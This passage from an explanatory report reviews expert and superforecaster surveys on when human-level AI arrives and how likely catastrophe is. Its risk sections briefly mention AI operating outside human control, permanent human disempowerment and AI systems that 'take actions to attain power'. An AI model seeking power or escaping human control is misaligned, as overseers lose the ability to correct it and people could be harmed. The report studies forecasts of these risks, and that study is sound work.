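The panel has its own biases. About 28% of first-round experts had ties to effective altruism, a movement that funds much work on AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at a leading AI company, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to underrepresented groups and found that the main results barely changed. Weighting corrects for the shortage of company researchers only if those who joined think like those who didn't, which nobody can check from the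 panel's answers.

In the round held from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, asked about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The standard is how people performed in 2025.
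- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

Under this definition, the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If AGI does come, the median expert put the chance of its arriving by 2039 at 25%, by 2050 at 50%, and by 2065 at 75%. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, but reached 50% slightly earlier, in 2047, if it comes. A forecaster who shared all the median expert's views would put the overall chance of AGI at 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065.

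LEAP's 2050 and AI Impacts' 2047 are based on different definitions. LEAP leaves out physical work, which should bring its date forward, since a machine that meets the HLMI definition would have to outperform people at plumbing as well as law. But LEAP also requires that the system be on sale and that most panelists accept that it qualifies, and both requirements push the date back. The organizers have committed to running the panel for at least three years, so it may no longer exist to vote in 2050, and forecasters who expect no prize for a correct answer have less reason to think hard about it.

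Panelists' expectations of AI's impact have risen somewhat. In summer 2025 and again in this round, the institute asked how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier inventions. On a 10-point scale where electricity is an 8, the average answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Across both groups and the public, three-quarters of participants stayed within a point of their first answer.

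In a widely quoted LEAP result, Murphy and colleagues reported that experts saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, the scenario closest to what company leaders predict. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the question actually asked what share of panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030. An expert certain of moderate progress could therefore answer 20% if they expected a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected the wording but said that its main findings still held. The 23% is still a useful sign of how experts expect their colleagues to vote, but not of how likely rapid progress is.

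### Doubts about scaling

Neither project's headline question is about how AI would reach human level. The 2025 AAAI survey came closer to covering this. In it, 76% of the 475 respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

People often quote this as evidence that AGI is far off, but it gives no date. The meaning of "current approaches" has also shifted, because developers have since changed how they train models as well as making them larger. If AGI came from a large language model combined with a new way of learning, both the doubters and the companies that built it could say they had been right all along.

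### Forecasts that have come due

Benchmarks offer the clearest test of forecasters, because their predictions can be compared with published scores. In late 2025 LEAP asked about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The model solved five of 15 problems, so luck may have helped. But the institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, which cover mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

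The experts' next forecast looked too low within three weeks. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task would take a human expert. When LEAP's spring 2026 round opened on 20 April, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks 80% of the time, and the median expert expected that to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the round had closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes at the same success rate. That increase was more than four-fifths of what experts had expected by December.

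The same panelists forecast when a model would reach a time horizon of eight hours, roughly a working day. The median forecast was 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters. Mythos's time horizon was about 1.4 doublings short of eight hours. If each doubling took a full year, far longer than the last one took, a model would reach eight hours in autumn 2027.

The AI Impacts milestones are harder to score. Grace and colleagues listed 39 tasks and called a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year of deciding to. A laboratory can show that a task is feasible by doing it, but if none tries, its feasibility remains unknown. In 2023 respondents gave at least a 50% chance that building a payment-processing website from scratch would be feasible by 2028. Coding agents have very probably made it feasible already. Respondents gave all but six of the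 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within 10 years.

Those six tasks best show what researchers thought would be difficult: working out the physical laws of a virtual world, replicating a machine-learning paper, wiring a house, doing a machine-learning study good enough for a leading conference, routinely proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals, and solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it reached either mathematical milestone. In the combined forecasts, solving the long-standing problem even came after HLMI, which is impossible if HLMI means doing every task.

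The Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, was proved three years after the survey. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who worked on the proof with Claude, released it on 20 November 2026 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Lean's community certified it the next day. The survey's milestone required AI to solve a problem "without more input from humans", and Alpöge had guided the approach, although Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". OpenAI came closer to meeting that condition in October. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), it gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Retraction Watch reported solutions or progress on 372 of them.

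LEAP had asked about the same prizes in 2025. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. The 2030 forecast is the one to examine, because an event given a 60% chance can happen without proving the forecaster wrong. Experts and superforecasters both put the chance by 2030 at about 20%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

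LEAP's rules for judging the outcome make these forecasts look less pessimistic. LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, accepts the solution. The institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. A proof therefore had to be published by the end of 2028 to count by the end of 2030. The only earlier prize, for the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, came after seven years. If the institute takes as long to accept the Riemann proof, LEAP will have to record that AI had not solved a Millennium Prize problem by 2030, and forecasters who thought AI couldn't do it will earn good scores.

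Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, put the chance at 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said his company might be about a year and a half from solving one of the problems, and Mayland thought other panelists had either missed this or given it too little weight. A different company solved a problem first, but Hassabis's forecast was closer than the panel's.

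Forecasters outside LEAP did little better. On the forecasting website Metaculus, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) had attracted 230 forecasters by about November 2025, who together gave AI a 38% chance. In *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (Metaculus, 2024), 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035, though for a harder achievement, in which AI works independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the result.

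These forecasts were all too cautious, but that doesn't show that every forecast about AI is. Organizers like to ask about benchmarks because someone will publish a score, and developers can train models against anything with a clear score. In areas that are harder to score, researchers have sometimes been too hopeful. AI Impacts asked about 18 tasks in 2016, and by 2023 the forecast dates for 15 of them had moved later. Murphy and colleagues also cite bold forecasts from company leaders, who predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026, which is almost over, and 2029.

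### Where AI still falls short

Epoch AI, a research group, tested six recent models on tasks taken from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it reports that none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Two versions of Claude reached the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings.

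The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. The same generation of models can do very well in mathematics, perhaps partly because a program such as Lean can check each step of a proof, and the model can try again if a step is invalid. No program can check whether a research report has missed the point, so the model has to rely on its own judgment, which Epoch's results suggest is poor.

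Benchmarks can hide such differences. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, but when Epoch's staff graded the work by hand, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable. Epoch is a single organization with demanding standards, and its tasks don't represent office work in general. But LEAP's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that can't meet one research group's ordinary standard for staff is still some way from meeting that definition.

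The Remote Labor Index covers a broader range of work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 to test AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and it measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. At the time, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Fable succeeded on 41.3%, and GPT-6 Astra and the older Claude Opus 5.5 each on about 21%.

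AI still fails on nearly six in ten of the index's projects, too many for a human freelancer to keep many clients, which is good evidence that it remains immature. But its success rate rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, which is equally good evidence against assuming it will stay that way. The remaining projects may be harder than the ones AI can already do, in which case progress will slow before the success rate reaches 100%.

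### Does AI already speed up its own development?

Any forecast that reaches to mid-century depends on whether AI starts to accelerate AI research. In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts asked 299 people about the argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than 10 times faster within five years. Of these, 29% thought the argument likely to be right, 24% gave it about even odds and 47% thought it unlikely.

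Companies now have some conflicting evidence of their own. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed one new model's unusually good score to more computing power and investment in its organization. But at the end of November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

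Both statements could be true. If each advance is harder to find than the last, AI may be doing a large share of the work just to keep progress steady. A company would then depend on AI for its gains without getting faster. But the two accounts differ on what produced the recent gains, and the October one deserves more weight because it is based on measurements, even if only the company can check them. METR, however, estimated that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace, mostly with AI's help. The two companies may be in different positions, or they may be measuring different things.

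### Which claims about immaturity survive

The evidence best supports the claim that today's AI is unreliable. People still have to check its work, and often redo it, on Epoch's tasks, on freelance projects and in Google DeepMind's own code. The mathematical results don't contradict this, because a model can discard a thousand failed proofs and keep the one that a computer accepts, while an employer who asks for a report usually wants the first one to be right.

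The claim that AI can only repeat what people already know is no longer true in mathematics, which LeCun had already treated as an exception. Epoch's finding that models reuse existing ideas gives the claim some support in other kinds of research. It is still unknown whether AI will need a new method to reach human level. The doubts some AAAI members had about scaling haven't been disproved, though no result from 2026 could confirm them.

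HLMI includes physical work such as wiring a house and performing surgery, but none of the tests described here involves either task. AI could meet LEAP's definition of AGI years before it meets AI Impacts' definition of HLMI.

The claim that human-level AI is decades away has become harder to defend. Forecasters whose median date for AGI is 2050 have recently underestimated how quickly AI would improve at coding and mathematics, which is a reason to expect AGI sooner than they do. How much sooner depends on whether AI can make similar progress on work that a computer can't check. Epoch's test suggests that AI is lagging on such work. The jump on the Remote Labor Index suggests that the lag may not last long, because the index counts a freelance project as a success only if it is as good as a professional's work, which a computer can't check.

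## How likely is catastrophe? Why surveys of experts give different answers

Researchers who expect human-level AI within a few decades still disagree about whether it would be a disaster. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe at 99%, while LeCun puts it at effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Surveys could show where most experts stand between these extremes, but their results are far apart too:

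| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, October 2023 | 2,778 authors at leading AI venues | Four questions about the chance that advanced AI leads to extinction or something similarly bad | Medians of 5% or 10%; between 38% and 51% gave at least 10% |
| Forecasting tournament, June to October 2022 | 169 superforecasters and experts | The chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median of 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts |
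| Safety leaders, February 2026 | 59 people attending a summit on existential risk | The chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | Median of 25% |
| UCL survey, June and July 2024 | 4,260 AI researchers | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% of answers named existential risk |

The medians range from 0.38% to 25%, a roughly 66-fold difference, partly because the surveys asked different questions. The tournament figures are for extinction alone, while AI Impacts and the summit's organizers also counted disempowerment, and the summit question didn't mention AI. The UCL figure is the share of answers that put existential risk ahead of every other worry, not a probability.

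### Four questions in one survey

Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point. Respondents then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They also answered one of three more direct questions, assigned at random:

| Outcome | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
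|---|---|---|
| The long-run impact of HLMI is extremely bad | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | 51% |

These answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way for AI to cause a catastrophe, since people could also use it to build a biological weapon. A catastrophe through loss of control therefore can't be more likely than an AI catastrophe of any kind, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Respondents were assigned at random, so the two groups are unlikely to have held very different views. A specific cause is probably easier to picture, and people tend to give higher probabilities to things they can picture.

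The means are also inconsistent. The mean was 9% for an extremely bad outcome, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment. An extremely bad outcome is the broader category, so its number should be higher. The 9% may be low because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes. Wording therefore changes the result within this survey by a factor of about two, which is small compared with the gaps between surveys.

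The median probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome has been 5% in every AI Impacts survey since 2016. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer, but the share of respondents who gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Respondents evidently didn't assume that AI would be more dangerous if it came sooner.

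In 2023, 68% of the researchers surveyed thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

Other polls of researchers have found similar or somewhat lower levels of concern. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, the median respondent gave an extremely bad outcome a 2% chance. In a 2022 survey of 327 researchers in computational linguistics, 36% agreed it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. "Plausible" could mean 1% to one person and 30% to another, so that result can't be converted into a probability.

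### Do the questions assume the danger?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the questions in the 2023 AI Impacts survey and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some questions required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubted that most respondents were analysing the risk carefully, and they didn't have to defend their numbers. He would rather fund research that assesses each risk and benefit.

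Assuming that HLMI will exist can raise estimates of the risk. Someone who sees a 60% chance that HLMI will ever exist, and a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome if it does, sees only a 3% chance of such an outcome from HLMI. But the three direct questions didn't include this assumption, and their medians were no lower.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers are concerned about existential risk, and that at least one survey should ask them. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she adds that people had often assumed nobody working in AI was worried, and that even rough guesses can disprove this. Governments also have to act on guesses about the future, whether or not anyone states them. She agrees with Dietterich that the forecasts aren't very reliable. Her defence supports the claim that many researchers see a serious risk, but gives little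 support to 5% as an estimate of that risk.

She also concedes that it is unclear what respondents had in mind. The direct questions combine extinction with disempowerment, and some respondents wrote about dangers other than extinction in their comments. News stories that report the result as a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity are therefore misleading.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey but later regretted it, and objected that it didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Grace and colleagues also asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. One trait, "take actions to attain power", is central to a well-known argument for extinction risk, and it was the only one with a median answer below "even chance". Many respondents who saw some risk of catastrophe may therefore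 have been thinking of later systems, or of people misusing AI.

### Who replies?

AI Impacts has received money from funders linked to effective altruism, and critics suspect that its survey attracts people who already fear AI. But the invitation didn't mention risk. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could have seen extinction mentioned only on the third page, the last one they could view without answering a question.

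About 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. AI Impacts considers a worst case in which the least worried 5% dropped out and the least worried 5% of those remaining skipped the direct question about extinction. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is still a 5% chance.

Grace's best evidence against selection bias comes from respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken the survey because they feared AI, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. People who had thought more about the subject gave somewhat higher estimates, so if they were overrepresented, they could have raised the mean without changing the median.

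Differences in response rates could also have lowered the result. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and their median estimates of extinction or disempowerment were higher. Women were about 66% as likely to respond, and they generally expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad.

These checks make it unlikely that worried researchers responded in unusually large numbers, but they are worse at detecting whether dismissive researchers stayed away, as Dietterich did. In 2024 AI Impacts asked non-respondents why they had not taken part, and two of the 12 who answered mentioned concerns about the consequences of such research. Twelve people are too few to estimate how common these concerns are.

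The people who didn't respond could have changed the result substantially. About 58% of the 2,704 people who answered the question about long-run outcomes, or roughly 1,570, gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. If everyone who didn't answer would have given less than 5%, those 1,570 would make up only 8.5% of the 18,459 researchers contacted. It is very unlikely that all the non-respondents would have answered that way, but a much smaller difference between them and the respondents would pull the median below 5%.

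### Superforecasters and experts

A survey respondent may spend a few seconds on the chance of extinction, while participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had four months. The 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts, made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. According to Rose Hadshar, the organizers designed the incentives to reward accuracy and arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

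The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters, 3% among AI experts, 2% among experts on nuclear and biological risks, and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk in general. The groups were small, and the 95% confidence intervals, which show the uncertainty due to sample size, run from 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters and from 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts.

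Experts were also more worried than superforecasters about dangers other than AI. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* puts the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6% for experts in the relevant fields and 1% for superforecasters. But the two groups disagreed most about AI.

Everyone in the tournament forecast the same outcome over the same period, so differences in wording or dates don't explain why the AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. The two groups still disagreed after months of argument. Experts may know of dangers that superforecasters miss, or may have chosen their field because they were already worried. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may not have been typical of experts.

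Superforecasters have a poor record on AI, although their record is the usual reason to trust them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were already known. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%.

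This doesn't mean the experts are right about extinction. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended existing trends. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk. Someone who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics has a reason to reconsider when powerful AI will arrive, but may still be right that people will keep control of it.

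More results may not settle the disagreement soon. The participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-term questions. If both groups expect much the same over the next few years, they will have little reason to change their minds about 2100 during that time.

### Percentages and odds

The institute also found that people's answers can depend greatly on how the question is asked. When it polled college graduates, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, was 5%. In a follow-up, it gave participants examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million.

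A question that asks for a percentage suggests answering with a whole number from 0 to 100. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely might write 1% or 5%, then change it to "1 in a million" after reading the odds of being struck by lightning. If AI researchers think the same way, their answer of 5% may express a vague sense that the risk is real.

Grace doubts that this explains her results. She argues that a researcher who meant 0.0001% and thought the answer had to be a whole number would write 0% or 1%, so it's hard to see why they would write 5%. Many others wrote 10% or 50%, which are even less likely to be attempts at a tiny number. She also points out that people who have thought more about AI's dangers, and have presumably seen more examples of unlikely events, give higher estimates. These are good arguments against a rounding error, but they are weaker against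 the possibility that many researchers have no particular number in mind and choose one suggested by the form.

The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which lowered the answers. The lower answer also isn't necessarily more accurate. If an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs hits Earth once every 100 million years, and one such impact in ten would wipe people out, the chance of extinction from an asteroid between 2022 and 2100 is about 1 in 13 million. That alone is higher than the graduates' estimate for all causes together. Randomly assigning AI researchers to one format or the other would show how much their answers depend on the format.

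### Asking people who are already worried

The 59 safety leaders were attending the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a mean of 34%, and the middle half fell between 14% and 50%. The lowest answer matched the median for three of AI Impacts' four questions.

The question behind the respondents' 25% median covered catastrophe from any cause, so the figure isn't an estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone. One respondent said that most of their figure came from the effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilization. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Respondents also disagreed about whether people would count as disempowered if AI ran the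 world but preserved human values.

The organizers acknowledged that people who work on existential risk have usually already concluded that it is serious. One critic complained that the organizers had also chosen guests partly for sharing certain ideas, then recommended essays promoting some of those ideas. An organizer replied that many guests had probably answered before reading the essays. The guest list matters more than the essays, because people who think the risk is negligible have little reason to lead organizations devoted to it.

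A public audience can be just as unrepresentative. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, people at an event at Harvard answered a version of AI Impacts' direct question. Before the event, their median answer fell in the 40–60% band and the mean was 50.5%. Much of the difference from AI Impacts' results is probably due to the audience having chosen to attend. But the question also differed slightly, respondents chose from bands instead of writing a number, and AI had advanced for more than two years since the AI Impacts survey.

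Excluding everyone with a special interest would create a different problem. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had limited exposure to basic ideas in AI safety. Safety specialists know those ideas, but they may have chosen their field because they were already worried about the risk. A survey of either group alone can't show how much its answers reflect what people know and how much they reflect who chose to enter the field.

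### What the UCL survey measured

O'Donovan and colleagues drew their sample from 43,325 preprints in AI, machine learning, computer vision and language processing, posted between January 2020 and February 2024. The preprints had 165,226 authors, and the team invited 99,516 of them at random. It offered no payment and sent two reminders. The survey ran in English only, from 20 June to 22 July 2024.

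Respondents worked in 92 countries. Of those who named a country, 25% were in the United States and 11% in Britain, while 29% of respondents lived in the European Union. Men made up 81% of the sample, and 71% of respondents had a doctorate.

The question about their one greatest worry drew 3,718 answers, which respondents wrote in their own words. The team sorted them by hand into 51 categories, and could put one answer into as many as three. These were the most common categories, along with two smaller ones that bear on catastrophe:

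| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| General effects on society | 5.2% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Poor performance | 4.0% |
| Regulation | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
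| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

No single worry dominated. Existential risk came up about a third as often as malicious use, the most common category. A broader measure of concern about catastrophe would also include alignment and control, and disempowerment. An answer about uncontrolled AI causing extinction could be in more than one of these three categories, so the share of answers in at least one of them is somewhere between 4.0%, if the categories overlap completely, and 8.4%, if they don't overlap at all.

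Even an exact total would be hard to interpret. One answer under "alignment and control" was about relying on AI for important decisions without knowing whether it serves people's interests, which could apply to a welfare system. A fear that terrorists will use AI to make a virus might be counted under "malicious use" instead.

People often quote the 3.4% as if it contradicted AI Impacts' median of 5%. An invented group of 1,000 researchers shows that both can be true:

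| Chance of catastrophe they give | Researchers | Of these, name existential risk as their greatest worry |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 | 0 |
| 5% | 200 | 4 |
| 10% | 400 | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 34 |

The median estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 5%. Although 40% of the researchers put the chance at 10%, only 3.4% name catastrophe as their greatest worry. The others might think of it as distant, or feel more strongly about fraud and job losses that are already happening.

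Real answers follow the same pattern. In the survey with the 5% median, Grace and colleagues also asked how much concern 11 possible developments deserved over the next 30 years. For the spread of false information, 86% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme", more than for any other development. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked seventh by level of concern.

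However, the UCL result doesn't confirm the 5%, because it would be the same if the other 96.6% of answers came from people who saw no risk of extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues take the small share as a sign that researchers see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence. The result does show that most researchers put other problems first, but they could do that and still expect superintelligence.

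In the same survey, 87% of researchers said the benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks. Only 9% said the risks are greater, compared with 28% of the British public in a separate poll. This fits with AI Impacts' finding that most researchers are optimists who still see some chance of disaster. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which the largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits.

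Grace criticized the UCL survey for its low response rate and for not reporting any attempt to measure how non-respondents differed. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer. Nobody knows whether that raised or lowered the share naming existential risk. Grace also called the choice of people to survey opaque, but the paper published in March 2026 explains it.

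### National security professionals in 2026

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent survey of 111 American specialists in fields such as defence, intelligence, diplomacy and technology policy. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government or still did. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, sent 350 invitations and collected answers between 30 April and 15 July 2026.

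The median respondent saw a 33% chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, and the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75%. Yet a majority put the chance of AI-driven extinction within 50 years below 1%. Many respondents must therefore expect that people could survive a loss of control or recover from it. "Outside human control" could also mean anything from one runaway agent to a permanent takeover.

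The survey also asked about an outcome between those two, an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, and 26% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance. The same group could look alarmed or relaxed depending on whether a report cited only the 33% figure or only the extinction figure.

Respondents also said how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. The largest group, 35%, set the limit below 1%, while 12% would accept a risk of 20% or more. Another 24% were too unsure to give a number.

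Tkeshelashvili and colleagues highlight that 61% put the actual risk at or above their own limit. That figure covers only the 56 people, about half the sample, who gave usable answers to both questions. It also includes the 16% whose estimate and limit fell in the same range, so it could count someone who put the risk at 2% but would accept 4%. Only 25 of the 56 people (45%) clearly thought the risk was higher than society should accept.

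The survey has familiar weaknesses. The institute recruited respondents through professional networks and referrals, so the sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important issue. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter, supported the survey. But respondents' alarm can't be a reaction to the Hugging Face hack, because the survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed it.

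## Do forecasts explain policy preferences?

Researchers' support for slowing AI down is only loosely related to whether they expect human-level AI soon or think it could well end in catastrophe, though either belief is an obvious reason to want a slowdown. In the UCL survey, those who thought AGI inevitable were more in favor of fast development than those who didn't. In a much smaller survey, the people who wanted delay tended to doubt that anyone could switch off a misbehaving AI.

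The best test would compare each respondent's forecast with the policy they prefer, but few surveys have published results that allow this. Most report separate totals for each question, which show only the minimum number of respondents who held both a given forecast and a given policy preference.

### Where respondents took their first degree

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 11 years sooner than everyone else. Grace and colleagues also found that this group gave different answers about the outcome:

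| Median probability | Asia | North America | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI is extremely good in the long run | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 17.5% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment (direct question) | 10% | 5% | 5% (Europe) |

Respondents with the shortest timelines were more hopeful, but when Grace and colleagues asked them directly about extinction, their median estimate was twice the usual one. They did not assign a higher probability to extremely bad outcomes when they had to divide 100% among five possibilities.

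The doubling may exaggerate the difference. Many people answer such questions with a round number, exactly 5% or 10%. If 48% of one group and 52% of another answered 10% or more, and everyone else answered 5%, the medians would be 5% and 10% although the two groups hardly differed. The gap in timelines is better established, because in 2016 and 2022, too, respondents educated in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those educated in North America.

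All these figures record where people studied, not where they live, so they can't show what researchers living in Asia think, let alone what they want from their own governments.

Grace and colleagues also do not compare how fast researchers in different regions want AI to progress. Their regional figures show that short timelines can go with both more hope and more fear, so the effect on policy preferences is unclear. They have published the anonymized answers, so anyone could make the comparison.

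### Researchers who think AGI is inevitable

O'Donovan and colleagues compared respondents' views on whether AGI is inevitable with their views on how fast AI should be developed. The 51% who thought AGI inevitable were keener on rapid development, but also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5% versus 1%).

These two findings may describe different people. Among 1,000 researchers who think AGI is inevitable, about 50 would name existential risk or alignment. Even if all 50 opposed rapid development, the other 950 would still make the group as a whole appear to favor it.

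People who think AGI is inevitable also do not always want AI developed as quickly as possible. In the whole sample, 29% wanted this and about 40% did not, according to Tech Brew. At least 43% of those who thought AGI inevitable therefore did not endorse full speed, a minimum that assumes everyone in the 29% thought it inevitable.

Optimism probably accounts for some of the link, since respondents who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely to see more benefits than risks. The word "inevitable" may also account for some of it, because a researcher who thinks nobody can prevent AGI may see little point in holding back, or may want their own country to develop it first. O'Donovan and colleagues didn't define AGI or ask when it would arrive, so we can infer little from their result about short timelines.

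Among researchers who did not believe in AGI, 10% named hype as their greatest worry, compared with 2% of those who did. That worry can also lead people to want strict rules. Gebru and Bender, for example, want companies to be held accountable for what their products do.

Many researchers who viewed AI favourably also wanted caution. Tech Brew reports that 54% saw more benefits than risks, 33% thought them roughly equal and 9% saw more risks. Since about 40% opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, at least about 31% must have opposed it without believing that the risks were greater. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), a fuller account of the same survey, adds that researchers thought it more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits.

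The kind of policy people want may depend more on what they worry about than on how much they worry. Nearly a quarter of the answers about the greatest worry concerned malicious, mistaken, excessive or uncritical use. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, notes that this fits with calls from technology optimists to regulate how people use AI and leave its development alone. A researcher who fears fraud could want heavy penalties for fraudsters without objecting to faster research. But two-thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world effects, and only a quarter thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images.

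### Tool or agent?

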